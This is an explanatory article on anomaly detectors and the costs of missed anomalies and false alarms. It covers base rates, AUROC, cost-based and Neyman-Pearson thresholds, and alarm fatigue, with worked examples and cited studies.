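# Anomaly detectors where errors are costly: missed anomalies, false alarms and the limits of simple models

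## What is an anomaly detector, and how can it be wrong?

An anomaly detector is a program that sorts through many cases, nearly all of them ordinary, and raises an alarm on the few that depart from normal in a way someone needs to know about. Banks run them on card payments, hospitals on the records of patients who may be developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and factories on parts at the end of the line. In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) trace formal definitions of "discordant observations" back to the nineteenth century. They define an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Most of the difficulty lies in defining what is normal, since a daily mean temperature below freezing is an anomaly in the Amazon but normal in Antarctica.

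A detector can miss an anomaly or raise a false alarm on a normal case. These errors seldom do equal harm, and the difference depends on the job. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) compares a test for dangerous bacteria in food, where a miss can put a customer in hospital, with a check for bubbles in paint, where a miss at worst annoys a customer. False alarms cause waste and downtime, and they lead staff to stop trusting the alarm.

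### From measurements to an alarm

In an invented example, sensors on a water plant's pump report a bearing temperature of 71 °C and a vibration of 4.1 mm per second. Over a year of healthy running, the temperature averaged 60 °C with a standard deviation (the typical spread) of 5 °C, and the vibration averaged 2.5 mm per second with a standard deviation of 0.5. The temperature is now 2.2 standard deviations above average and the vibration 3.2. A very simple detector adds these two numbers to get an anomaly score of 5.4. A higher score means a more unusual case.

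The detector raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold, which someone has to choose. Wheat and colleagues run the detector on healthy cases, sort the scores, and set the threshold so that the share of healthy cases at or above it equals the false-alarm rate acceptable at the plant. If that rate is 1%, and 1% of healthy readings score 4.0 or more, the threshold is 4.0. The pump's score of 5.4 is above the threshold, so a technician inspects the pump.

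Ranking cases is therefore separate from deciding which ones to act on. One can change the threshold without changing the detector, and the right threshold depends on how bad a missed anomaly is compared with a false alarm.

### What the detector learned from

The pump detector needed only healthy records. Other detectors learn from past cases that experts have labelled normal or anomalous (supervised learning), or from unlabelled data that probably contain a few unnoticed anomalies (unsupervised learning).

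A detector that learns only from normal cases is usually called "semi-supervised". *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?*, a 2026 paper, uses the word this way. Ruff and colleagues call that usage confusing and reserve the word for data where a few cases are labelled as normal or anomalous and many are unlabelled. Below, "semi-supervised" means learning from normal cases only.

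The choice of training data matters most when a new kind of anomaly appears. A detector trained on labelled anomalies may have no information about other kinds. As Ruff and colleagues point out, anything that is not normal counts as an anomaly, so a collection of known anomalies is rarely representative of the rest. *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) demonstrates this with coloured digits. An image classifier trained on a broad set of stand-in anomalies reached an AUROC (a measure of ranking, explained below) of 98 out of 100. The same kind of classifier reached only 75 when its labelled anomalies were all blue digits. It had apparently learned to detect blue, and its training had not included anomalies such as a cyan five or a yellow eight.

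Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, found the same weakness on a larger scale, in a benchmark of 36 methods and 61 datasets. In one test they trained detectors on anomalies that lay far from normal, then added unfamiliar kinds that lay closer to normal to the test data. Detectors designed to learn from a few labelled anomalies performed best when every test anomaly was of a familiar kind. Their performance fell sharply as the share of unfamiliar kinds rose, and on pictures of metal nuts one of them gave the unfamiliar defects anomaly scores near zero. Sets of decision trees and general models pretrained on tables of data used the same labels, but their performance fell much less, so using labels does not make this failure inevitable. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021) reports that training on labelled anomalies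 that resemble normal cases can make a detector worse at finding anomalies of a different kind.

A detector trained only on normal data has no such bias, because it measures only distance from normal. For the same reason, it has no information about which departures matter. In the benchmark by Yao and colleagues, methods that model normal patterns performed consistently but poorly as new kinds of anomaly appeared, and one of them raised far too many false alarms on the metal nuts.

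A detector trained on an unlabelled mixture has to assume that anomalies are rare and scattered. If the same fault has occurred many times in the training data, those cases form a cluster, and a method that compares each case with its nearest neighbours will treat the cluster as normal. No single unlabelled method covers every kind of anomaly. In *ADBench* (2022), a large earlier benchmark, the best method for cases far from all the others was not the best for cases that are unusual only compared with their immediate neighbours.

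Using simulated factory data, Wheat and colleagues found that detectors trained only on normal examples did better than those trained with labelled faults when there were fewer than about 20 faulty examples. With around 30 to 50, the detectors trained with labels matched or beat them. Adding more healthy examples hardly helped. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Zhong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that a small network trained with labels matched complex networks trained without them after only five to seven recorded failure episodes. These counts are closer than they look, since one episode supplies many labelled moments. However, in another comparison by Zhong and colleagues, with 12 recorded episodes, an old linear method that uses no labels had the best average rank. Wheat and colleagues also drew their training and test faults from the same distribution,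 so their count applies to further faults of the same kind and not to new kinds.

### Counting the errors

Every case ends in one of four outcomes: a true alarm, a false alarm, a miss or a correct all-clear. Three rates summarise them.

- Sensitivity is the share of anomalies that raise an alarm. The miss rate is one minus this.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that raise an alarm.
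- Precision is the share of alarms that are real anomalies.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports counts for a model that estimated the probability of cancer in 894 women with an ovarian tumour. A probability of 10% or more counted as an alarm. The table shows these counts beside those for an invented detector that checks 100,000 cases, of which 100 are anomalies, with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate.

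| | Ovarian tumours | Invented detector |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 894 | 100,000 |
| Anomalies | 434 | 100 |
| True alarms | 414 | 90 |
| Misses | 20 | 10 |
| False alarms | 164 | 999 |
| Correct all-clears | 296 | 98,901 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 36% | 1% |
| Precision | 72% | 8% |

The invented detector has by far the better false-alarm rate and by far the worse precision. Eleven of its twelve alarms are false. The cause is the base rate, the share of all cases that are anomalies: 49% among the tumours, 0.1% in the invented example. One per cent of 99,900 normal cases is a much larger number than 90% of 100 anomalies. Writing $s$ for sensitivity, $f$ for the false-alarm rate and $b$ for the base rate,

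$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

If the tumour model's two rates stayed the same in a population where one woman in a thousand has cancer, its precision would drop from 72% to about 0.3%.

People are bad at guessing this. Ignoring the base rate is called the base-rate fallacy, a term that *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) credits to a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel. Axelsson (1999) brought the idea into computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. He then imagines a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that catches all 20 needs a false-alarm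 rate as low as one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms are real.

He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a detector's usefulness more than its sensitivity does. The formula supports this for the 100,000 cases. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% increases precision only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% increases it from 8% to 47%.

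Accuracy, the share of all cases the detector gets right, is close to useless here. The invented detector is 99.0% accurate, but one that never raises an alarm, and so misses every anomaly, would be 99.9% accurate because it would be right about all 99,900 normal cases.

### What AUROC leaves out

Research papers mostly report a different number, AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every anomaly scores higher than every normal case. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold.

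An advantage of AUROC is that it does not change with the base rate. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) lists common test datasets in which anomalies make up from 0.19% to 90% of cases. On the dataset with 90% anomalies, random guessing scores about 0.90 on a popular precision-based metric, while its AUROC averages 0.5 on every dataset.

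But AUROC does not depend on a particular threshold, while a detector in use always has one. Van Calster and colleagues show that dividing every probability from the tumour model by 100 leaves the ranking, and therefore AUROC, unchanged, yet no woman would then reach the 10% threshold and the model would miss every cancer. Wheat and colleagues provide a less artificial example. They generated their own data, so they could build an ideal detector, which scores each case by how much likelier it is under the true distribution of faults than under that of healthy parts. On two problems this detector had an AUROC of 99%, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it missed 7.4% of the faults in one and 15% in the other.

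The invented detector illustrates the same point. Its curve passes through 90% sensitivity at a 1% false-alarm rate, and joining that point to the curve's two ends with straight lines already encloses an area of 0.945. Eleven in twelve alarms are false at that setting, even though many readers would consider an area of 0.945 excellent.

Van Calster and colleagues still defend the measure. They see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading", since it correctly measures how well a model ranks cases. That seems right, and they add that no value of AUROC is high enough to make a model useful. AUROC becomes a problem when it is the only number reported. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), major validation studies of the tools that assess defendants before trial typically report AUROC but rarely the precision at the threshold in use.

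### What a model can represent

Detectors also differ in capacity, the range of patterns a model can represent. Suppose the pump should run hot when it works hard and cool when it idles. It is then a fault for the pump to run hot while idling or cool while working hard.

A weighted sum of measurements, with a fixed number of points per degree and per unit of load, cannot catch both faults without false alarms, however much data or tuning it gets. Whatever the weights, the scores of the two faulty states have the same total as the scores of the two healthy states. If both faulty states score at or above the threshold, at least one healthy state must too.

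A decision tree handles the pump easily by splitting the cases by load and applying a different temperature limit to each group. A set of trees combines many such splits. A neural network computes many weighted sums, applies a simple non-linear function to each and feeds the results into further sums. This lets it produce curved boundaries and form its own combinations of raw data such as images or sound.

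Models with more capacity also have drawbacks. *Deep Learning Advancements in Anomaly Detection* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the older statistical methods as simple, light on computation and easy to interpret, but notes that many of them assume straight-line relations or simple distributions that real data seldom follow. Larger models can fail in other ways. For instance, a network that should rebuild only normal cases may rebuild an anomaly just as well. A simple model can also do a complicated job if it has the right input. An engineer can solve the pump problem without a tree or a network by giving the weighted sum one extra measurement, the size of the gap between the actual temperature and the temperature expected at that load.

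### Three causes of a miss

A detector can miss an anomaly because its threshold is too high. For example, a failing pump might score 3.8, higher than nearly every healthy pump, but go unflagged because the threshold is 4.0. A low enough threshold would catch any anomaly, so a miss should be blamed on the threshold only if lowering it would have caught the anomaly with a tolerable rate of false alarms. A threshold can end up too high by accident when the training data contain unnoticed anomalies. *DQS* (2025), a paper on monitoring data that arrive over time, describes how these anomalies raise the highest score treated as normal, which in turn raises the threshold.

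A detector can also miss an anomaly because its model cannot represent the pattern. The weighted sum misses the pump with two opposite faults for this reason alone. Lowering the threshold is a poor remedy here, because the faulty pump's score is among the normal ones and the alarm would also go off for many healthy pumps.

A detector can also be wrong because the data did not contain the signal. Sometimes the measurements of the case itself look normal, as when a crack changes neither temperature nor vibration. Wheat and colleagues' ideal detector missed faults for this reason. Faulty and healthy parts overlapped in the measurements, so no model of any size could have separated them better. Sometimes the training examples lack the necessary information. The classifier that learned from blue digits had enough capacity, but its examples had no information about cyan or yellow.

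Each cause needs a different remedy. Changing the threshold takes a minute but produces more false alarms. Too little capacity calls for another model or a better-chosen input, and a missing signal calls for a new sensor, another blood test or a wider set of examples. The last two causes are hard to tell apart in practice, because outside a simulation nobody has the ideal detector to compare with. If a richer model finds the anomaly in the same measurements after the same training, capacity was probably the problem. If it does not, the signal may be absent, or the richer model may not be good enough.

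## Where should the alarm threshold sit?

A simple rule turns the costs of the two errors into a threshold. Suppose a detector gives each case a calibrated probability $p$ of being an anomaly, so that about 2% of the cases it puts at 2% really are anomalies. An alarm is wrong with probability $1-p$, and a false alarm costs $C_{FP}$. Staying silent is wrong with probability $p$, and a miss costs $C_{FN}$. On average, an alarm costs no more than silence when

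$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} \le p\,C_{FN}, \quad\text{which means}\quad p \ge \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this rule and notes that the costs need not be money but can also be wasted time or the severity of an illness. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a miss costs as much as 50 false alarms, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If the two errors cost the same, it is 50%, which is the default in scikit-learn, a widely used programming library. The library's tutorial, *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, warns that this default is most likely not the best choice.

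At a threshold of 2%, about 49 in 50 of the cases that only just raise an alarm are normal. These false alarms are justified because missing the one anomaly would do at least as much harm as all 49 of them. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

Both costs in the formula are differences. $C_{FN}$ is how much worse it is to miss an anomaly than to catch it, and $C_{FP}$ is how much worse it is to flag a normal case than to leave it alone. A hospital pays to treat sepsis whether it finds the infection early or late, so only the harm from the delay counts as the cost of a miss. Mistakes are easy to make here. Elkan found one in a public dataset on German bank loans, whose cost table assigns 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to a correct decision. Refusing a loan leaves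 the bank's cash unchanged whoever the applicant is, so both kinds of refusal should have the same entry. The mistake distorts the totals but leaves the threshold at one in six, because refusing someone who would repay is 1 worse than lending to them, whether the table records that as a cost or as a lost profit.

### The same rule on the curve

The rule also works without calibrated probabilities, provided that someone has measured the detector's sensitivity $s$ and false-alarm rate $f$ at each threshold. Provost and Fawcett (2000), in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, write the expected cost per case, with $b$ as the base rate, as

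$$b\,(1-s)\,C_{FN} + (1-b)\,f\,C_{FP}.$$

Two settings cost the same if the line joining them on the ROC curve (sensitivity plotted against the false-alarm rate) has the slope

$$m = \frac{1-b}{b} \times \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}}.$$

The best threshold is the point where the curve has this slope. To the left of that point, a small rise in the false-alarm rate adds enough sensitivity to reduce the total cost of errors, but to the right it does not. In Provost and Fawcett's example, there are five normal cases for each anomaly. With equal costs the slope is 5, which puts the best point low on the curve, where there are few alarms. If a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the slope is 1/5 and the best point is much further up.

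The two rules give the same threshold. At any threshold, the slope of the curve is the relative frequency of that exact score among anomalies divided by its relative frequency among normal cases. Multiplying the slope by the odds $b/(1-b)$ gives the odds that a case with that score is an anomaly. Where the slope equals $m$, those odds are $C_{FP}$ to $C_{FN}$, which correspond to the probability threshold.

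### The 100,000 cases again

The hypothetical detector from the previous section, with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate, misses 10 of its 100 anomalies and raises 999 false alarms. Suppose a lower threshold gives 99% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate, so the detector misses one anomaly and raises 9,990 false alarms. The lower threshold prevents nine misses and adds 8,991 false alarms, or 999 for each miss prevented. It is therefore better only if one miss does more harm than 999 false alarms.

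Two other policies, never raising an alarm and always raising one, need no detector. The table gives the total cost of each of the four policies, counting one false alarm as one unit.

| Cost ratio | Never alarm | 90% sensitivity, 1% false alarms | 99% sensitivity, 10% false alarms | Always alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | **500** | 1,049 | 9,995 | 99,900 |
| 50 | 5,000 | **1,499** | 10,040 | 99,900 |
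| 2,000 | 200,000 | 20,999 | **11,990** | 99,900 |
| 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,999 | 109,990 | **99,900** |

At a cost ratio of 50, the more sensitive setting costs twice as much as having no detector. The 90% setting is the cheapest of the four for any ratio between about 11 and 999. At ratios below about 11, never raising an alarm is better, and at ratios above about 90,000, inspecting everything is better.

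The probability threshold applies to the least suspicious case that raises an alarm. Precision averages over all alarms, so it can look acceptable even when some of them aren't worth raising. With a cost ratio of 200, for example, an alarm is worth raising if it has at least a 0.5% chance of being real. The lower threshold adds 9,000 alarms, of which only nine, or 0.1%, are real. These fall well short of 0.5%, even though about 1% of all alarms at that threshold are real.

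### How much a detector can save

A detector is worth using only if it does better than both policies that need no detector, always raising the alarm and never raising it. Drummond and Holte (2005) argue in *Learning to Live with False Alarms* that when anomalies are rare, a detector often barely improves on the less costly of the two. They modelled the scores of anomalies and normal cases as two overlapping normal distributions and calculated how much an ideal detector would save. In their best example, it saved 80% of the cost of the better policy when the classes were balanced, 50% at an imbalance of about 10:1, and 25% at about 50:1. In two examples with more overlap, it saved almost nothing beyond 20:1.

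Drummond and Holte measure class imbalance after weighting it by costs, so their ratio is the slope $m$. With a base rate of 0.1% and a cost ratio of 50, the imbalance on their scale is 20:1 rather than 999:1. Costly misses therefore help to justify a detector, but Drummond and Holte note that the user then has to tolerate many false alarms. They add that a learning algorithm can do little if the events are rare and not costly.

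How bad this is depends on how much the two distributions overlap. Two normal distributions as far apart as in Drummond and Holte's best example give about 59% sensitivity at a 1% false-alarm rate. The invented detector has 90% sensitivity at that rate, and at the same 20:1 imbalance it still cuts the cost by 70% compared with never raising an alarm. Drummond and Holte also found that the savings shrink faster when the distributions have heavier tails than the normal, and more slowly when the tails are lighter.

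Drummond and Holte can only speculate about whether real problems overlap this much. They ran C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on three public datasets, and in each it became worse than the trivial policy once the imbalance was high enough. This happened at about 4:1 for hepatitis patients and beyond 100:1 for voting records. But they used the program's default settings, and Elkan points out that when anomalies are rare, C4.5 often prunes its tree until it labels every case "normal", so some of the loss may come from the program rather than the overlap.

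They also answer the objection that a small saving is still worth having by saying that a company has to judge savings as a percentage of its total costs. This reply is weak, because a 5% saving on a very large loss can easily pay for a detector that is cheap to run.

### When a single miss does all the damage

So far we have assumed that each miss adds the same cost. *Metric anomaly detection via asymmetric risk minimization* (Kontorovich, Hendler and Menahem, 2011) drops this assumption. It assigns a cost of one unit to each false alarm and a single high cost if the detector misses any anomalies, however many. This suits a computer network, where one intruder who gets in may do all the damage, but not sepsis detection, where each missed patient is a separate harm.

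With this change, the detector with 90% sensitivity is never the cheapest of the four policies in the 100,000-case example, whatever the size of the charge. If misses are independent, it is almost certain to miss at least one of the 100 anomalies, which triggers the large charge on top of the cost of 999 false alarms. At 99% sensitivity, the chance of at least one miss is still 63%, but this setting is the cheapest when the charge equals the cost of between about 27,000 and 142,000 false alarms. Below that range it is cheapest never to raise an alarm, and above it to inspect every case.

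The detector of Kontorovich and colleagues learns only from normal examples. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) describes its simplest form, which assumes that a known distance separates every normal case from every anomaly. The detector raises an alarm on any case farther than this distance from all the normal examples in its training data. If the assumption holds, it catches every anomaly, and its only errors are false alarms on normal cases unlike any in its training data. Maurer estimates the false alarm rate by counting the training examples that lie farther than the chosen distance from all the others. With 10,000 examples, one of his guarantees puts this estimate within about eight percentage points of the true rate, 95% of the time. That margin is wide for a plant that can tolerate a false alarm rate of only 1%. The assumption of a known gap is also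 strong, since healthy and faulty parts overlapped in the simulation by Wheat and colleagues.

Others have found that limiting the chance of even one error is too strict. *Sequential anomaly identification with observation control under generalized error metrics* (2024) gives this as the reason for more lenient criteria, such as limiting the chance of missing a chosen number of anomalies or more.

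### Limiting an error instead of pricing it

If nobody can estimate the cost of one type of error, one can cap its rate and make the other type as rare as possible. This is the Neyman-Pearson approach from statistical hypothesis testing. Provost and Fawcett cap the false-alarm rate and pick the detector with the highest sensitivity under the cap. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) caps the miss rate and minimises false alarms, for cases where the aim is to limit the worse error rather than the total cost. In the invented example, a 1% cap on false alarms leads to the 90% setting, and a 1% cap on misses leads to the setting with 9,990 false alarms.

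If a threshold is chosen because it meets the cap on past data, its true error rate will exceed the cap about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) show this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each and, for each one, chose the threshold that kept the capped error at or below 5% in the sample. Only about half of these thresholds kept the true rate below 5%, because a sample rate of 5% is as likely to be an underestimate as an overestimate. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several splits of the data, did no better.

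Their remedy is to hold back some cases of the class that the cap protects, score them, and choose the threshold by rank. The binomial distribution gives the safety margin needed for the sample size. With 500 held-back normal cases and a 5% cap on false alarms, the obvious method lets 25 of them raise an alarm. The rank method allows only 16, so the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% at most one time in twenty. The method makes no assumption about how the scores were produced, so it works with any scoring model, even one whose scores are not probabilities. A bad model still meets the cap but makes more errors of the other kind.

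Setting a threshold that keeps the miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 held-back anomalies, and keeping it below 1% requires at least 299. Many users have far fewer. Wheat and colleagues fixed the false-alarm rate instead, because their main training sets held between about five and 50 faulty parts but up to 10,000 healthy ones.

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018) presents a method that guarantees a detection rate without labelled anomalies. The method needs one set of clean normal data, one set of mixed data and an upper bound on the share of anomalies in the mixture. Comparing the scores in the two sets gives a rough estimate of how the anomalies' scores are distributed. Someone must supply the upper bound, either from domain knowledge or by inspecting a sample.

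These guarantees also assume that the labels are correct and that future cases resemble past ones. According to *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026), wrong labels make the standard rank method too cautious. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (2025) develops a version for settings where both the normal cases and the anomalies have changed since most of the data was collected.

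Capping an error rate, rather than assigning costs to errors, is the natural choice when a regulator or a contract already sets a limit. A cap also needs no estimate of the base rate. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) argues that practitioners find error costs harder to interpret and choose than a limit on an error rate. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review, adds that minimising cost gives no guarantee about either error rate. Both papers come from statisticians who work on caps, so some partiality is likely, but their arguments are sensible.

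Staffing can also determine the threshold. Provost and Fawcett consider a workforce that can process a fixed number of cases, where the best policy is to send it the most suspicious cases up to that number. A threshold that produces 10,089 alarms is impractical for a team that can check only 1,100 cases.

A cap on false alarms still implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Choosing the 90% setting over the other three policies makes sense only if a miss is between 11 and 999 times as bad as a false alarm. A manager who caps false alarms at 1% but believes that a miss is as bad as 5,000 of them has chosen the wrong cap. It helps to work out the range that any cap implies, if only to see whether anyone is willing to defend it.

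### Costs that nobody knows

The cost rule needs a ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm, and researchers often assume one. *Early Classification of Time Series* (2024), a benchmark of methods that must decide before all the data have arrived, sets a miss at 100 times a false alarm. *A cost-sensitive approach for managing intrusion alerts in OT environments* (Howe, Morin and colleagues, 2024) estimates the ratio for attacks on industrial control networks, but the estimate relies on several guesses. For an electricity network, it puts a false alarm at $10 of an analyst's time. For a miss, it starts from an average loss of about $1 million for a momentary outage in four US cities. It assumes that 1% of missed attack messages lead to such a loss, which gives $10,000, and then divides by four because the data contain four types of malicious message. The result is $2,500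 per miss, or 250 times the cost of a false alarm.

The 1% is a guess, and the last step is hard to defend, because missing one type of attack does not become cheaper when other types exist. Howe and colleagues know that their figures are uncertain and test four scenarios. For one of them, their text describes a tenfold increase in the cost of a miss, but the cost they list, $250,000 per missed message, is a hundred times the original. This lowers the probability threshold from about 0.4% to 0.004%. Compared with a model that treats all errors alike, a model trained on the original costs raised 65% more false alarms, and one trained on the higher costs raised 921% more.

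A rough ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost is often enough. Provost and Fawcett suppose that a false alarm costs between $10 and $20 and a miss between $200 and $250, so the ratio lies between 10 and 25. In their example, the same detector is best across this whole range, and only its threshold needs fine adjustment. With a wider range of costs, three detectors are each best for part of it. In the 100,000-case example, people who put the ratio at 20 and people who put it at 900 can agree on the 90% setting. It makes sense to work out which ratios would change the decision before arguing about the exact figure.

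Costs also vary from case to case. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the amount of the payment, so a large payment needs a lower threshold than a small one. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) points out that an analyst can often check a dense cluster of false alarms together but must check scattered ones separately. The formula also allows only two actions, while many detectors can refer a doubtful case to a person.

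A harder problem is that whoever sets the threshold may not bear the cost of the misses. Howe and colleagues cite research showing that industrial and commercial customers bear most of the losses from a power cut, and they suggest that a utility might raise its estimate of the cost after learning of these losses. A utility that counts only its own losses will choose a higher threshold than its customers would want. Even if it calculates correctly, it may be wrong to leave out its customers' losses, and more data about the detector won't show whether it is.

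### Scores that are not probabilities

The probability rule does not apply directly to a detector trained only on normal data. The failing pump's score of 5.4 measured its distance from normal. Converting that score to a probability of failure would require knowing how failing pumps score and how common they are, which can't be learned from normal data alone. If there are enough labelled anomalies, one can measure sensitivity at each threshold and use the slope rule. Without any, one can directly set only the false-alarm rate, and the cost of a miss can guide that choice only informally.

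Some models produce numbers that look like probabilities but are not calibrated. Elkan's example is naive Bayes, a simple method that treats every measurement as independent evidence. It usually ranks cases correctly, but its probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1, so Elkan recommends finding the threshold by experiment on labelled data instead of trusting the formula.

A probability that is right for the training data can also be wrong in use if the base rate has changed. Suppose a developer trains a detector on equal numbers of anomalies and normal cases, and it gives a new case a 90% probability of being an anomaly. The odds are 9 to 1, but only if half of all cases are anomalies. If the true base rate is 0.1%, the prior odds are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1, so the correct odds are 9 to 999, or a probability of 0.9%. At a cost ratio of 50, this case should not raise an alarm. Elkan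 gives a formula for this correction, which is valid if the mix of cases has changed but anomalies and normal cases still look as they did in training.

### First and last inspections

The costs of misses and false alarms also depend on what happens after the detector's decision. Wheat and colleagues describe two production lines that combine an automatic detector with a second, more accurate inspection. On one, the factory discards flagged parts and sends the rest to the second inspection, so a false alarm wastes a good part, but the second inspection can still catch a miss. On the other, parts that pass the detector ship immediately, so a miss reaches the customer.

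The best threshold for the same detector can change with the inspection that follows it. In an invented example, discarding a good part costs $40 and a faulty part that reaches a customer costs $2,000. With no second inspection, the cost ratio is 50 and the threshold is about 2%. If an inspector rechecks every part that the detector passes and catches 90% of the faults among them, a miss costs $200 on average, the ratio falls to 5 and the threshold rises to about 17%. If the inspector instead rechecks only the flagged parts, at $4 each, and recognises the good ones, a false alarm costs $4, a miss still costs about $2,000 and the threshold drops to about 0.2%.

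The 90% has to be the inspector's success rate on the faults that the detector misses. If both rely on the same camera images, the inspector may not be able to see those faults either. In that case, the cost of a miss is much closer to $2,000 than to $200.

In a worked example with thyroid patients, Ruff and colleagues aim for a miss rate close to zero and accept more false alarms, because flagged patients can go on to more thorough tests. They expected about 12% of people to be at risk of a thyroid disorder, and set the parameter that governs how many cases the detector treats as unusual slightly higher, at 15%.

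### Changing the threshold or the training

Costs can also be applied during training, by giving each anomaly more weight or discarding some of the normal examples. Elkan proves how much rebalancing corresponds to a given threshold. At a cost ratio of 50, keeping one normal example in 50 and leaving the threshold at 50% should give the same decisions as training on all the data and setting the threshold at 2%. But he advises against rebalancing because it has little effect on how Bayesian methods and decision trees learn. He recommends training on the data as they are and then setting the threshold from the costs. Discarding 49 of every 50 normal examples also loses information.

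Experiments support him only in part. *From Data to Decision* (Ali, Prilepsky and colleagues, 2025) compared resampling, changes to training and changes to the threshold for detecting failures in fibre-optic networks. Adjusting the threshold improved F1, which combines precision and sensitivity, by up to 15.3%, more than the other methods did. But F1 doesn't measure what the errors cost, and adjustments after training helped little in identifying which type of failure had occurred.

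Howe and colleagues measured the costs of weighted training, cost-based thresholds and both together against those of a model with no cost information, in four scenarios for the electricity network and four for a 3D-printing system. Using both gave the lowest cost in seven of the eight scenarios. On the electricity data, thresholds alone cut costs by 14% to 51%, and weights alone by 45% to 74%. On the printing data, thresholds alone raised costs in three of the four scenarios, in one case to 13 times the original level.

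Howe and colleagues blame this on the printing data, in which attacks were less rare. That explanation seems incomplete, because the cost rule holds at any base rate. A single threshold chosen to minimise cost can do worse than the default only on new data, because the default was one of the options. Their system instead sets a separate threshold for each type of attack and chooses the type whose score exceeds its threshold by the most. It also finds those thresholds on the training data, where a model's scores tend to look better than on new cases. Either of these could explain the failure, and neither is a reason to reject a single threshold that has been checked on separate data.

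Weighting is useful when the model is too simple to fit the whole problem. Such a model has to be wrong somewhere, and the weights influence where, whereas moving a threshold only changes where the finished ranking is cut. But weights fix the cost ratio during training. If analysts' pay goes up or the plant adds a second inspection, recalculating the threshold takes one line of arithmetic, while a weighted model has to be retrained.

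## Why do false alarms matter if misses are worse?

An alarm prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. The cost rule is based on the assumption that somebody always will, so it counts only a wasted inspection against each false alarm. But anomalies are rare, so most alarms are false even with a good detector. People who learn this may respond late or stop responding, which hospital researchers call alarm fatigue. A real alarm that nobody answers does the same damage as a miss.

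If $s$ is the detector's sensitivity and $r$ is the chance that someone responds to a real alarm, then

$$\text{share of anomalies acted on} = s \times r.$$

Suppose a detector has 95% sensitivity but raises so many false alarms that staff answer only half of its alarms. Of every 100 anomalies, the detector misses five and staff ignore the alarms for another 47 or 48, so they act on only 47.5%. A higher threshold lowers sensitivity to 80%, but staff now answer 90% of alarms and act on 72% of anomalies. With these illustrative response rates, the less sensitive setting works much better. The more sensitive one would need a response rate of about 76% to match it.

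The $r$ in the formula is the response to real alarms, which can differ from the response to alarms in general. A nurse who can tell at a glance that an alarm is false may ignore most alarms and still answer nearly all the real ones.

It also matters whether the alarms are ranked. At its lower threshold, the invented detector raises 10,089 alarms from 100,000 cases, and 99 of them are real. A team that can check only 1,100 alarms will find about 11 anomalies if it picks at random, but at least 90 if it starts with the highest scores, because the top 1,089 alarms are the ones that the higher threshold would have raised. Bank investigators can sort flagged payments this way, but a nurse can't sort alarms that all sound alike and need an immediate response. Sepsis alerts can put doctors in a similar position.

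Where false alarms make staff less likely to respond, each one wastes an inspection and adds to the number of real alarms that staff later ignore. The threshold should then be higher than one calculated from the simple cost ratio.

### A month of alarms in intensive care

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive-care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 audible alarms a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

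Four nurse researchers then judged 12,671 alarms of six heart-rhythm types, using the full set of recorded signals. They found that 88.8% of the alarms were false. The share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97% for one kind of slow rhythm. When pairs of researchers rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%. A single patient produced 45% of all the alarms, so the overall figure is not a good guide to the share of false alarms for a typical patient.

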